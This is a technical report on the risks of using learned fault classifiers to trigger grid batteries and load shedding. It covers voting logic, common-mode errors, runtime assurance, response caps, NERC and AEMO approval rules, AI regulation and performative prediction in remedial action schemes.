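Schemes that each work correctly can still harm the grid when they act together. Suppose a state that has separated from the rest of the grid has 7,000 MW·s of stored energy and loses 400 MW of generation. One scheme discharges 400 MW of batteries, and another sheds 250 MW of load because the frequency is falling. Neither response was a false alarm, but together they leave the state with a surplus of 250 MW, and its frequency starts to rise at 0.9 Hz per second.

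AEMO warns that schemes close to one another, or with inputs in common, can trigger a chain of operations. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of schemes, from 45 pairs with 10 schemes to 190 with 20, before counting the order in which they act. AEMO also found that control room tools don't always show the status of each scheme, and that engineers often lack good simulation models of the schemes.

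AEMO warns that a fast battery could make a scheme on Tasmania's grid less effective. The scheme lets some double-circuit lines run at up to 95% of their thermal rating. If one circuit fails, the scheme reduces or trips generation so that the remaining circuit doesn't overload. Basslink, the undersea cable to Victoria, then reduces its flow to make up for the lost generation. Engineers made Basslink's frequency controller faster than the island's hydro plants for this purpose. A battery could react even faster and replace some of the lost generation itself, so Basslink would reduce its flow by less.

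Two controllers can also give one battery opposite instructions. A remedial action scheme for the loss of a South Australian interconnector limits how strongly selected batteries respond during a major disturbance, so that they don't make the remaining link unstable, but droop control makes the same batteries respond more as the frequency falls further. AEMO says planners need to balance the battery capacity they assign to each purpose.

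Load shedding, the usual backup when a battery fails to respond, can also make a power shortfall worse. On a sunny day, the rooftop solar panels on a distribution line may produce more power than the customers use. Disconnecting that line removes more generation than load, so the frequency falls faster.

### Many batteries with one model

Suppose each of 20 batteries rated at 100 MW has one false alarm a year and discharges for ten minutes in response. If the false alarms are independent, two of them overlap about once in 140 years, so the grid nearly always has to absorb only 100 MW at a time. If all 20 batteries use the same model and receive the same misleading input, they discharge together once a year. The 2,000 MW surplus then makes the frequency of the 70,000 MW·s grid start to rise at 0.7 Hz per second.

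Testing the classifier on one battery at a time would give the same result in both cases, because each battery has the same number of false alarms. The designer also needs to know what share of the errors the batteries have in common. If that share is 10%, the 2,000 MW event happens about once in ten years.

If the batteries share a model, even a correct warning can also trigger too large a response. If the grid loses 400 MW and the classifier triggers all 20 batteries at full power, the surplus is 1,600 MW. Droop control avoids this because each battery's power falls as the frequency recovers, but an on–off trigger needs a way to divide the shortfall among the batteries.

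Different classifiers may still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same simulated faults or use the same sensor data. Splitting the 20 batteries into four groups of five, with a different model for each group, would limit the effect of one model's error to 500 MW, but a faulty shared measurement could still affect all 2,000 MW.

Shared settings have already caused simultaneous failures. In South Australia's 2016 blackout, after three transmission lines were lost, protection systems at nine wind farms cut their output by 456 MW because several of the farms had the same unsuitable settings. About 850,000 customers lost power. A software supplier can also be the common cause. In August 2025, one provider's update led to wrong forecasts for 34 plants.

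Because a few manufacturers supply most of the inverter-based plants in eastern Australia, AEMO keeps a register of problems with their simulation models. It has also considered a control fault that makes a battery swing between full discharge and full charge in less than one cycle (20 milliseconds). For a 350 MW battery, that would be a change of 700 MW. Tesla opposed additional control schemes against sudden changes in battery power, but AEMO maintains that the schemes are worth considering, even though it doesn't expect such faults to be common.

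### Voltage, oscillations and the Iberian blackout

A response designed to correct the frequency can make a voltage problem worse. Long lines that carry little power raise the voltage. If a battery near a city discharges, distant generators supply less power, so the lines carry less and the voltage tends to rise. Shedding load has a similar effect. A battery's inverters can offset this by absorbing reactive power, but only if the scheme commands them to or they already control the voltage.

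The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how serious a voltage problem can be, although a fault classifier did not cause it. In its final report (ENTSO-E, 2026), a panel of 49 experts found that many factors had interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output, and generators disconnecting in Spain. The panel called the system's inability to control high voltage a "key" factor, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026).

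Generators that are absorbing reactive power hold the voltage down, so when one disconnects because the voltage is too high, the voltage rises further and may cause the next to disconnect. A classifier that detected only the loss of generation might trigger a battery to discharge at full power. That would replace the lost energy, but it would not correct the high voltage and could raise it further.

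Oscillations can also start in the converters that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. A grid-following converter follows the grid's voltage, but on a weak grid its own current noticeably changes that voltage. This is the same kind of feedback as in the on–off battery, but continuous and much faster. In one of AEMO's simulations of Victoria, the voltage settled after one generating unit tripped at the Loy Yang power station, but kept oscillating after two units tripped because too few large machines remained to hold it steady.

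A scheme that checks only total generation could miss this difference. Its battery might replace every megawatt from the two units and still leave the voltage oscillating. A battery with grid-following inverters could add to the oscillation. AEMO has recommended that a future review study oscillations as a priority risk, including how to find their source while they are happening.

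## Limiting what a wrong prediction can do

Designers can limit the harm from a wrong prediction without making the classifier more accurate, but limiting the harm from false alarms usually leads to more misses, and vice versa. The evidence comes from calculations, rule-based protection schemes and learned detectors tested on simulated grids. None of it involves a learned classifier controlling a large battery on a real grid.

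### Voting between detectors

A scheme can combine the outputs of several detectors before it acts. Suppose each of two detectors has probability f of indicating a fault when there is none and probability m of missing a real one, and their errors are independent. If either detector can trigger the response (one-out-of-two logic), the false-alarm probability is 1 − (1 − f)², or roughly 2f when f is small, and the probability of missing a fault is m². If both must agree (two-out-of-two), the false-alarm probability is f² and the probability of missing a fault is 1 − (1 − m)², or roughly 2m when m is small.

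With two-out-of-three logic, a false alarm needs at least two wrong detectors. There are three possible pairs, each with probability f²(1 − f), and all three are wrong with probability f³. The total is 3f² − 2f³, and the same formula applies to misses. If f is 1% and m is 5%, the results are:

| Logic | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | f = 1% | m = 5% |
| One-out-of-two | 1 − (1 − f)² = 1.99% | m² = 0.25% |
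| Two-out-of-two | f² = 0.01% | 1 − (1 − m)² = 9.75% |
| Two-out-of-three | 3f² − 2f³ = 0.03% | 3m² − 2m³ = 0.73% |

Two-out-of-two logic cuts false alarms a hundredfold but nearly doubles the misses, and one-out-of-two logic has the opposite effect. Two-out-of-three logic reduces both but requires a third detector.

ElectraNet proposed two-out-of-two detection for the scheme that would respond to the loss of a South Australian interconnector. Dayal's design rules are that no single failure may make the scheme operate when it shouldn't or stop it from operating when it should. The first rule is why two independent detectors have to agree, and the second is why the hardware is redundant. With only two detectors, the rules conflict, because if both must agree, one dead detector blocks the scheme. A designer could satisfy both rules by giving each of two hardware platforms its own pair of detectors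 and letting either platform act. With the same f and m, the false-alarm probability is then 0.02% and the miss probability 0.95%, close to two-out-of-three logic.

### When the detectors share a cause of failure

The formulas assume that the detectors make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 10% of each detector's errors have a cause that affects all of them, such as a faulty shared sensor:

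| Logic | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two | 1.89% | 0.70% |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.11% | 9.25% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.12% | 1.09% |

With these shared errors, two-out-of-two logic cuts false alarms by a factor of nine instead of a hundred. Adding more detectors can't help much, because the shared errors alone cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time. If the detectors are three copies of one classifier reading the same data, they share nearly all their errors and voting achieves almost nothing.

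*Using Fault Tree Analysis to Evaluate Protection Scheme Redundancy* (Sandoval, Ventura Santana and colleagues, 2010) estimates how much shared errors weaken redundancy in ordinary transformer protection, using the failure rates of relays, sensors, wiring and breakers. For about 16 hours a year, a single scheme would be unable to clear a fault if one occurred. Two schemes in one-out-of-two logic, where either can trip the breakers, would reduce this to 1.4 hours but double the rate of unnecessary trips. Errors common to both schemes, mostly in settings or design, would raise the 1.4 hours to 5.9 hours.

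Their two-out-of-three scheme had only 40% fewer unnecessary trips than the single scheme, because two of its three relays shared a power supply and current sensors. Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2010), in *Line Protection*, found a similar effect on dependability. A line's two-out-of-three scheme would be unavailable for 1.4 hours a year with separate components, but for 12.8 hours if two of the relays shared a power supply, a communication channel and sensors.

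Schweitzer and colleagues argue that careful review of settings does more to prevent shared failures than buying relays from different manufacturers. They work for a relay manufacturer, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but changing suppliers would not remove shared settings errors. Classifiers can also share errors through their training data, so a learned detector and a fixed rule that use different sensors are less likely to fail together than two classifiers.

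### Starting with cheap steps

A system doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and using its full response. It can take cheap, reversible steps on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before shedding load. Each step has its own threshold, which is its extra cost divided by the extra loss it prevents. Suppose an unmitigated fault would cost $10 million:

| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Threshold |
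|---|---|---|---|
| Stop charging and hold the energy | $200 | $0.5 million | 0.04% |
| Discharge the battery | $10,000 | $5.5 million | 0.18% |
| Shed 20 MW for ten minutes | $100,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| Shed another 180 MW for ten minutes | $900,000 | $2 million | 45% |

A system that took all four steps at once would need a threshold of about 11%. At a predicted probability of 5%, it would do nothing, while the staged system would discharge the battery for an expected gain of about $290,000. At 20%, the all-at-once system would shed all 200 MW for an expected gain of about $0.8 million, while the staged system would shed only 20 MW for an expected gain of about $1.3 million.

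Staging makes small false alarms more frequent because the first thresholds are so low. It also makes a miss more likely at the load-shedding stage, because a fault may develop before there is enough evidence to shed load, as could happen with a quick series of generator trips in South Australia.

Each later step should also require new evidence. A higher score from the same classifier may only reflect the same misleading sensor reading, and a persistence rule doesn't help if the reading stays wrong. A better condition for load shedding is that the frequency is still falling after the battery has reached full power, which shows that something has failed and that the battery wasn't enough.

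### Checking a physical measurement first

A scheme can also require confirmation from a measurement that the classifier can't influence before taking any action. This check works like two-out-of-two logic, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. It is worthwhile only if an unnecessary action would do enough harm to justify the extra misses.

The classifier in the earlier worked example gives nine correct warnings and 35 false ones a year. If the physical condition holds in 1% of quiet moments and fails to hold in 5% of real faults, the check would leave about one false alarm every three years and block 0.45 correct responses a year. For the battery, it would save about $350,000 a year in unnecessary discharges but lose $540,000 in prevented damage. For load shedding, it would save about $35 million and lose $0.8 million. A designer could therefore let the battery act on the classifier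 alone and apply the check to load shedding.

A common check is whether the fault would matter under current grid conditions. ElectraNet's proposed scheme would take no action when the two interconnectors together carried 800 MW or less, because the remaining link could cope if one failed. A scheme can detect a lost interconnector by looking for its flow dropping suddenly to zero, but Dayal warns that it has to ignore that signal when operators have scheduled zero flow.

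The rate at which the frequency falls is another possible check. On a grid with 70,000 MW·s of stored energy, losing 400 MW makes the frequency fall at 0.14 Hz per second, which would pass a check set at 0.1 Hz per second. With twice the stored energy, the same loss gives only 0.07 Hz per second, and the check would block a correct response. The setting therefore has to change with the grid's inertia.

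A frequency check cannot confirm a forecast failure, because nothing has failed yet. Waiting for that confirmation would lose the hours of warning that make the forecast valuable. Designers can use the forecast alone to decide whether the battery holds its charge, and still require a frequency check before the battery discharges.

A learned classifier can also check a conventional relay. *Machine Learning Classifier for Supporting Generator's Impedance-Based Relay Protection Functions* describes one that helps block a generator's relay during power swings from which the generator will recover. If the classifier is wrong, the relay may fail to trip during a real fault. *Practical Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme Using Decision Trees* describes a scheme that labels the grid "Stressed" or "Safe" from current measurements at a few places. A set of relays votes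 before tripping when the grid is stressed, and operates normally when it is safe. A wrong "Stressed" label makes a miss more likely, and a wrong "Safe" label leaves the relays with their ordinary risk of a false trip. Neither label can open a line unless a relay has detected a fault.

### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can't easily prove how a large neural network will behave, but they can prove that a simple controller will keep the grid within limits if the grid starts from a known set of conditions. Lui Sha and colleagues used this idea in the 1990s to design the Simplex architecture. The complex controller normally runs the system, while a monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller if the state nears the edge of the region from which that controller can recover. This is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking safety during operation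 as well as testing beforehand.

For a battery, the simple controller could be droop control, which stops discharging once the frequency is above normal. Suppose the designer wants to keep the frequency below 50.15 Hz on the 70,000 MW·s grid. A 350 MW discharge triggered by a false alarm raises it by 0.125 Hz per second. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the handover takes 0.5 seconds, the frequency can rise by 0.075 Hz before the battery's power changes. The monitor therefore has to hand over to droop control at 50.075 Hz.

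On a grid with a tenth of the stored energy, the frequency would rise by 0.75 Hz in the same 0.6 seconds, so no handover point near 50 Hz would be early enough. To keep a handover point of 50.05 Hz, the designer would have to limit the learned controller to about 47 MW. The calculation also assumes that nothing else goes wrong at the same time. If a 350 MW customer disconnected during the false discharge on the larger grid, the frequency would rise twice as fast and the handover point would have to be 50 Hz.

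Runtime assurance also helps with misses. A falling frequency can trigger the handover to droop control, which then responds, though later than a correct warning would have allowed. But a cautious monitor will sometimes interrupt a correct response, which makes partial misses more likely. The monitor also needs a dwell time to stop the two controllers from alternating.

Load shedding doesn't fit this design well. A battery can reverse its output in a fraction of a second, but customers who lose power may wait half an hour to get it back. A monitor that acts after the mistake can't undo that interruption, so the check has to come before any load is shed.

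A safety filter is a gentler alternative. It passes on the learned controller's command if that is safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible. To keep the frequency below a limit f_max, the filter can require

surplus power ≤ (2E / f₀) × α × (f_max − frequency)

where E and f₀ are the stored energy and normal frequency, as before, and α sets how quickly the frequency may approach the limit. Control engineers call the remaining distance to the limit a control barrier function. On the 70,000 MW·s grid, with α at 0.5 per second and a limit of 50.15 Hz, the filter allows a surplus of 210 MW at 50 Hz, 70 MW at 50.1 Hz and none at the limit. If the battery could follow these values instantly, the frequency would never pass 50.15 Hz.

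If a false alarm triggered a 350 MW discharge, the filter would immediately cut it to 210 MW and then reduce it further. After a real loss of 350 MW, the same discharge creates no surplus, so the filter would leave it unchanged. But the filter relies on an estimate of how much power the grid is short of. If that estimate is still zero just after a real loss, the filter will hold the battery at 210 MW when the grid needs 350 MW, which is a partial miss.

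### Caps on power, energy and repeated operations

A cap on the response limits the damage from any wrong prediction, including one that passes every check. Dayal gives maximum responses of 100 MW of battery discharge and 400 MW of load shedding when South Australia is importing, and 500 MW of generator tripping when it is exporting. Within those caps, the response would grow with the amount imported or exported. Losing the Heywood interconnector during an import of 1,000 MW would trigger 100 MW from the battery and 200 MW of load shedding.

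A cap could make the response too small for the largest events. ElectraNet avoided this by limiting the flow on the two interconnectors. Together they could import 1,550 MW under the ordinary N-1 criterion, but the company assumed only 1,300 MW, a level at which the capped response was enough in its simulations. The cap therefore prevents South Australia from using 250 MW of import capacity, even on days when nothing fails.

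Capping the energy used in each response saves charge for the next one. If the Waratah battery stopped after ten minutes at 700 MW unless an operator confirmed the response, each false alarm would use 117 MWh, compared with 700 MWh if the battery ran for an hour. The cap would also end a correct response too early if nobody confirmed it in time.

A cap on repeated operations stops a failing classifier from triggering the battery all day, but it can cause misses in a storm, when real faults come close together. If faults arrive at random, at an average of two an hour, and the scheme allows two automatic responses an hour, about a third of hours would have three or more faults, and the scheme would miss at least one in each of those hours. When it reaches the cap, the scheme could switch to a rule-based trigger instead of turning off.

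### Missing and unfamiliar data

A designer also has to decide what happens when measurements stop arriving. If one of three voting detectors fails, the scheme can either require the other two to agree or let either one act alone. With the earlier figures, requiring both gives a 9.75% chance of a miss, and letting either act gives a 1.99% chance of a false alarm for each decision. For load shedding, requiring both is usually safer. When the whole scheme is out of service, ElectraNet reduces the flow on the interconnectors so that the grid no longer depends on the scheme.

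Data that arrives can also be wrong. *Anomaly Detection and Mitigation for Dynamic Frequency Regulation in Hydropower-Battery Systems* (Singh, Hossain and Tucker, 2024) simulates a hydro plant and a battery that follow a power signal the grid operator sends every two seconds. A learned detector looks for signs that an attacker has altered the signal. When it finds them, the plant follows the average of the last ten good values. If the problem lasts longer than a set time (15 seconds in the simulation), the plant ignores the signal and runs in a local mode.

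The best detector found 86.5% of the attack samples, and 97.9% of its alarms were correct. Attacks made up about a quarter of the test data, so this works out to a false alarm in about 0.6% of normal samples, or about 270 a day at one decision every two seconds. That many would be unacceptable if each one shed load. Here, a brief false alarm only makes the plant follow a slightly out-of-date signal, but a long one would stop it from helping to regulate frequency.

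Data unlike anything in training are harder to handle because the classifier can be confident and wrong. A separate check can measure how far the current inputs are from the training examples, and the system can ignore the classifier when they are too far. This reduces false alarms from faulty sensors and wiring mistakes, but it makes misses more likely in the most serious disturbances, which are rare and therefore least like the training data. Here too, a fixed rule is a better fallback than doing nothing.

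### Sandia's HARMONIE scheme

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, worked with Texas A&M University on a remedial action scheme that combines a learned classifier with several of these measures. *Harmonized Automatic Relay Mitigation of Nefarious Intentional Events (HARMONIE)* (Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and its tests on simulated grids. The classifier uses voltage, current and frequency data and traffic on the grid's computer network. It gives separate probabilities for a cyberattack and a physical disturbance, so it can detect both at once.

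The label determines the response. In one test on a 9-bus grid, the loss of a generator and a line overloaded two other lines, and shedding load at two places relieved them. In another, an attacker blocked the load-shedding command by flooding the network with traffic. A firewall rule stopped the attacker's traffic, and the command went through. In other cases, the program that chose what to shed left some lines overloaded.

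The error rates depend heavily on the test:

- The final classifier made almost no errors on its validation data, about 120 windows of 32 seconds each. On training examples that the team had deliberately distorted, it missed 24.8% of physical disturbances and gave a false alarm in 8.9% of windows without one.
- An earlier version had a ROC AUC of 0.92 for physical disturbances when it learned from 900 windows. With only 100 windows, the figure was 0.60, little better than guessing, according to Hossain-McKenzie, Calzada and colleagues, in *Adaptive, Cyber-Physical Special Protection Schemes to Defend the Electric Grid*.

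The near-perfect result is weak evidence. About 100 of the validation windows contained no physical disturbance, so by the 3/n rule the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, or about 80 false alarms a day if the classifier made a decision every 32 seconds. Hossain-McKenzie, Jacobs and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result, because the dataset was small and they ran each simulation only once. They also couldn't check calibration, since every predicted probability was 1.0. The classifier averages its data over one-second periods, which suits overloaded lines better than a loss of synchronism.

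Groups of HARMONIE relays share measurements, calculate a common value such as the total load in an area, and vote on whether to act. Jacobs, Summers and colleagues explain in *Next-Generation Relay Voting Scheme Design Leveraging Consensus Algorithms* that reaching a common value takes several rounds of messages, which delays the response. A relay can be excluded if the value it reports differs from another's by more than 10%. In one simulation, the other relays detected and isolated a relay that was misreporting.

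The design uses 2k + 1 relays to tolerate k faulty ones, which is enough for a majority vote if every relay sends the same message to all the others, but a compromised relay might send different messages to different relays. Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, the algorithm the design draws on, requires 3k + 1 members for that reason, so tolerating one compromised relay would take four relays instead of three. The 2022 report also understates the risk of ordinary failures. It gives a failure probability of 0.0004 for two-out-of-three voting when each relay fails 2% of the time, but the formula gives about 0.0012, because any of the three pairs of relays can fail.

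The team ran out of time to compare the grid with and without voting during a network attack. In a test with false measurements, the detection software didn't work with the simulator, so the team assumed the false measurements had been detected and tested only the response. Because the relays vote on their own measurements, they could in principle stop a false alarm from the classifier. The published tests cover the classifier and the voting separately, so they don't show how often the vote would catch the classifier's mistakes or block its correct warnings.

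## Testing, approval and monitoring in service

An outside reviewer has to approve an automatic scheme before it may act on the North American grid, and the owner has to analyse every operation afterwards. The rules are written for schemes with fixed logic and set no error rate that a classifier must meet. This section draws on those rules, official proposals and guidance, and calculations that apply them to a learned trigger.

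### Review before a scheme may act

The mandatory standard for remedial action schemes in North America is NERC's PRC-012-2. It replaced rules that left the review of schemes to regional organisations. FERC had refused to approve those rules without seeing the regions' procedures. North America had about 550 schemes in 2016, more than half of them in the west, according to Henneberg and Erwin in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*.

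The owner of a new scheme sends its design to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. NERC gave the coordinator this job because it can see how schemes interact and rarely has a stake in any of them. The owner describes the contingencies the scheme covers, its actions, its detection logic and settings, and the supporting studies. The coordinator has four months to respond unless the two agree on another schedule. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service.

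The standard limits the harm one faulty component can do. If a malfunction makes the scheme operate by mistake, the grid must stay stable, without cascading outages, and equipment and voltages must stay within their limits. If a component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still perform as well as the standard requires for the event the scheme covers.

Owners can meet the second requirement without duplicating equipment. Suppose a scheme has to shed 150 MW and controls four blocks of 50 MW. If it always trips all four, it still sheds enough when one block fails to trip. But the grid then has to tolerate losing 200 MW of load when all four trip. The load in each block grows with demand, so a false operation that was once harmless may become harmful.

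A "limited impact" scheme is exempt from both requirements. To qualify, neither a false operation nor a failure to operate may cause or contribute to a cascade, uncontrolled separation, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations. A battery could easily pass the test for false operation and fail the one for failure to operate. A false 350 MW discharge barely moves the frequency of a large grid, but the scheme is not limited impact if two states' grids could fall out of step when the battery doesn't respond.

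Planners have to re-evaluate every scheme at least once every five years, because changes to the grid can make it ineffective or bring it into conflict with other schemes. Texas RE (2025) lists 1 January 2026 as the date for the first round. Owners also have to test whether each scheme detects the right conditions and takes the right actions, every six years for most schemes and every 12 years for limited-impact ones.

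The owner has 120 days after each operation, or failure to operate when expected, to analyse whether the conditions justified a response, whether the scheme worked as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had harmful side effects. If the analysis finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a plan to correct it.

### Retraining and the approval rules

The standard doesn't mention learned triggers, and it's unclear whether it covers them. NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined system conditions". A designer could argue that "the probability is above 0.83%" is such a condition, but nobody can list in advance the combinations of measurements that will push the probability above that threshold. A classifier that discharges a battery to keep the grid stable does the same job as the schemes the standard covers, so it is safer to assume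 it needs approval.

An owner needs a new review for any change to a scheme's logic, unless the change only corrects an existing error. Retraining changes the logic throughout the model, so it needs a review even if the inputs, hardware and actions stay the same. If the owner retrains every month and each review takes four months, four newer versions will exist by the time the coordinator approves the first. An owner might avoid the review by describing retraining as error correction, but the retrained model could have new errors that no reviewer has seen.

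A change to the level at which a scheme operates needs no review if nothing else changes. NERC's example is a scheme that sheds load when a line carries 1,000 amps; the owner may raise that level to 1,100 amps. An engineer can judge the effect of this change from the line's normal load. Engineers need test data to judge the effect of lowering a decision threshold, although it looks like the same kind of change. For the hypothetical forecaster tested on 10,000 quiet hours, lowering the threshold from 30% to 20% increases false warnings from 10 to 40.

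The component requirements don't fit a classifier well either, because a classifier can be wrong even when every component works. Henneberg and Erwin describe two-out-of-three voting as a way to prevent false operations. Three copies of one model would meet the requirement, even though they would make nearly all the same errors.

NERC notes that the worst false operation is often the one in which the scheme takes all its programmed actions. If the grid can withstand the battery's full discharge at any time, it can withstand that response from any version of the model. An owner could therefore seek approval for a fixed cap on power and energy that would let it change the classifier within that cap. The cap would limit the harm from each false alarm but would not reduce the number of false alarms or misses.

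The duty to analyse each operation would discourage frequent false alarms. The classifier in the earlier worked example triggers the battery 44 times a year, so if each analysis took the full 120 days, the owner would have about 14 open at any time. But misses could go unexamined. Henneberg and Erwin explain that if one half of a redundant scheme fails and the other half acts correctly, the failure doesn't count as an incorrect operation. A classifier with a rule-based backup could therefore miss every fault without any analysis being required, so the owner should record the classifier's and the backup's triggers separately.

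### Simulation, hardware tests and shadow running

In an ordinary simulation, engineers can test thousands of faults that would be too dangerous to create on a real grid. They can also include how the battery's response changes the measurements that triggered it. But the results are only as accurate as the grid model, and the simulation usually leaves out wiring mistakes, faulty sensors and harmless disturbances that nobody anticipated.

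Recordings from real lines contain some of those disturbances, so replaying them through the classifier is a better test of false alarms. But if the classifier discharges the battery two seconds into a recording, the remaining measurements won't show how the discharge would have affected the grid.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The computer sends the controller the voltages and currents it would measure on site and feeds the controller's commands back into the simulation. A more expensive version also includes a real inverter. These tests can reveal a slow communication link, a command with the wrong sign or a controller that keeps switching on and off.

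Hardware tests are slow because a simulated second takes a real second. A test of 10,000 ten-second disturbances takes about 28 hours, which is practical. But showing less than one false operation a year takes three quiet years, and hardware tests can shorten that only by running several copies at once. Even then, the quiet periods would come from a simulation.

Shadow running tests the classifier on the real grid. The classifier receives live measurements and records when it would have acted, but it isn't connected to the battery. The test includes missing data, bad sensors and the real base rate of faults. It is also the last stage at which it is easy to tell whether each warning was correct, because the classifier can't prevent the fault it predicts.

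A short shadow run gives little evidence about the rate of false alarms or misses. By the 3/n bound, six months without a false alarm is consistent with a true rate of up to six a year. A classifier that caught all ten faults in a full year could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%. If the owner retrains the model during the run, the earlier results apply only to the old version.

Shadow running also can't show whether the battery would have responded correctly or how the grid would have reacted. An owner can test the response separately by letting the scheme use a small part of the battery's power, such as 10 MW of a 100 MW battery. This test would reveal delays and commands in the wrong direction, but not an instability that appears only at full power.

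A battery owner can test a full discharge during normal grid operation, after warning the grid operator, for little more than the cost of the cycle. Load shedding is much harder to test on a live grid. For schemes that trip generators, AEMO suggests testing while the generators are already out of service, so engineers can check that the right breakers open without losing any power.

### Australia's proposed requirements

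Australia has no equivalent of PRC-012-2. AEMO published guidelines for remedial action schemes in 2022, but designers don't have to follow them. In June 2025, AEMO proposed a project to turn them into explicit requirements. It argued that the existing national rules leave designers to interpret when a scheme is necessary, and that the simultaneous loss of several elements is often considered so late in a project that only a complicated scheme is still possible.

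AEMO pointed to several past protection failures. On 13 February 2024, for example, two 500 kV lines in Victoria tripped, and the grid then lost another 2,690 MW of generation. This included all four units of the Loy Yang A power station, which protection systems disconnected.

The proposal covers these subjects:

- *Size.* AEMO would study how much generation or load a scheme can trip without endangering the grid, and set a maximum. At present, one false operation can cause a larger loss than operators normally plan for.
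- *Modelling.* Owners would have to supply models that include communication delays, measurement times and the time breakers take to open. Some schemes might also need hardware-in-the-loop tests.
- *Interaction.* Designers would have to account for existing and planned schemes. AEMO would limit the number and complexity of schemes, or require extra precautions for those that exceed the limits.
- *Audits.* Owners would regularly check that the settings on site match the design, and review the design as the grid changes.

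AEMO's account of the differences between the draft and the final version lists only one change to this proposal, its position in the report (AEMO). A year later, in its July 2026 review, AEMO listed the project as "ongoing" and was still deciding its scope.

In the Waratah scheme, 18 of the 36 monitored lines can normally trigger a response. Network companies are proposing more schemes. Victoria and South Australia plan new ones for the loss of their interconnectors, and AEMO expects these to need coordinated testing. The first design for a scheme to manage the loss of HumeLink, a new 500 kV connection in New South Wales, would have rapidly disconnected large amounts of generation and load, but later studies indicated that a simpler scheme or another measure might be enough.

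The proposal has no requirements specific to triggers that learn from data. Its maximum size would still apply to them, and its settings audits would too if AEMO treated the model version and threshold as settings. An auditor could then check that the model running on site is the one that passed the tests.

### Rules and guidance on AI

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them as safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act's introduction describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. A classifier that discharges a battery to prevent a blackout appears to fit this description, but software that decides when to sell the battery's energy probably doesn't.

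The company that supplies a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep automatic logs and make the system accurate and robust. It also has to design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. Nobody can approve or reject a battery discharge that starts within half a second, so oversight would mean deciding when to arm the scheme and being able to end a response early.

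The Act deals with retraining more directly than PRC-012-2. If a supplier describes planned changes in its first assessment, those changes don't require a new assessment. For example, a supplier might plan to retrain its model every three months on the same inputs and to use the new model only if it passes a fixed test. If a system keeps learning in service, the supplier must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's future inputs. For electricity supply, the supplier carries out the assessment itself, whereas NERC's standard requires approval from an outside body.

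These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for electricity supply and the other uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The United States has no comparable law for AI on the grid. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity industry and expected standards to lag behind its use. They recommend matching controls to the consequences of an error. Automatic protection may need a fallback system and manual control, while a tool that writes energy reports for customers can run with less supervision.

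Stewart and colleagues also write that large utilities can test several AI tools and build their own, but smaller ones usually buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to get them changed. A small utility might not know when its supplier has retrained a fault predictor. It would need a contract that requires the supplier to get its consent before each update and to share the test results for each version.

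In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in several other countries published guidance on AI in industrial control systems generally. The guidance recommends human oversight and designs that let the AI fail without disrupting critical operations. It does not set a maximum rate of false alarms or misses.

### When a success looks like a false alarm

Once a scheme can act, it affects the evidence about its own accuracy. Suppose the classifier in the worked example gives its 44 warnings in a year, nine of them correct, and the response prevents all nine faults. The tenth fault happens without a warning. The record then shows 44 responses with no fault and one fault with no response, which is a record that a useless classifier could also produce.

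The classifier's precision is about 20%, but the owner cannot determine this from the record. Counting all 44 responses as false alarms makes precision appear to be zero, while counting them all as successes makes it appear to be 100%.

A response is easier to evaluate when it limits the damage from a fault but doesn't prevent the fault itself. If a power station trips and a battery discharges, meters still record the lost generation. For South Australia's scheme, the uncertainty is whether the link to Victoria would have opened without the battery. When a response to a forecast prevents the failure, there can be no event to record.

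This makes the analysis that PRC-012-2 requires much harder for a learned trigger. An engineer can easily check whether imports exceeded 950 MW when a rule-based scheme shed load. To check whether a 20% chance of a fault justified a response, the engineer needs many similar cases and has to know what would have happened in each.

Retraining on the scheme's own record can make the classifier worse. Suppose a certain combination of wind and heat leads to a fault in 20% of hours, the scheme responds when the predicted risk is above 5%, and the response prevents nine faults in ten. In a year with 100 such hours, two faults occur instead of 20. A model retrained on that year alone would estimate the risk at 2%, so the scheme would stop responding. The next year would have 20 faults, and retraining on that year alone would correct the estimate and restart the response, so the scheme would work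 only every other year.

Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that a prediction changes the outcome it is about. Correcting for it with arithmetic is risky because the owner rarely knows precisely what share of faults the response prevents. Dividing the observed 2% by the share it fails to prevent gives 20% if the response prevents 90% of faults, but 10% if it prevents 80%.

The owner can spot some problems by counting warnings, without knowing whether faults followed. The classifier in the example should average between three and four warnings a month. If warnings came independently, 12 or more in one month would happen by chance about once in 2,300 months. A storm could also cause such a cluster, so the owner should check the weather and the sensors before concluding that the model is at fault. A drop in the number of warnings is harder to detect, because a month with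 none would be fairly common.

### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct remedy is to withhold the response to some warnings, chosen at random, and see whether a fault follows. Withholding 10% of the 44 responses each year would give about 22 cases in five years. If faults followed four of them, the estimated precision would be 18%, but the 95% confidence interval would be 5% to 40%. Each withheld response also loses about $235,000 in expected benefit, or about $1 million a year in total.

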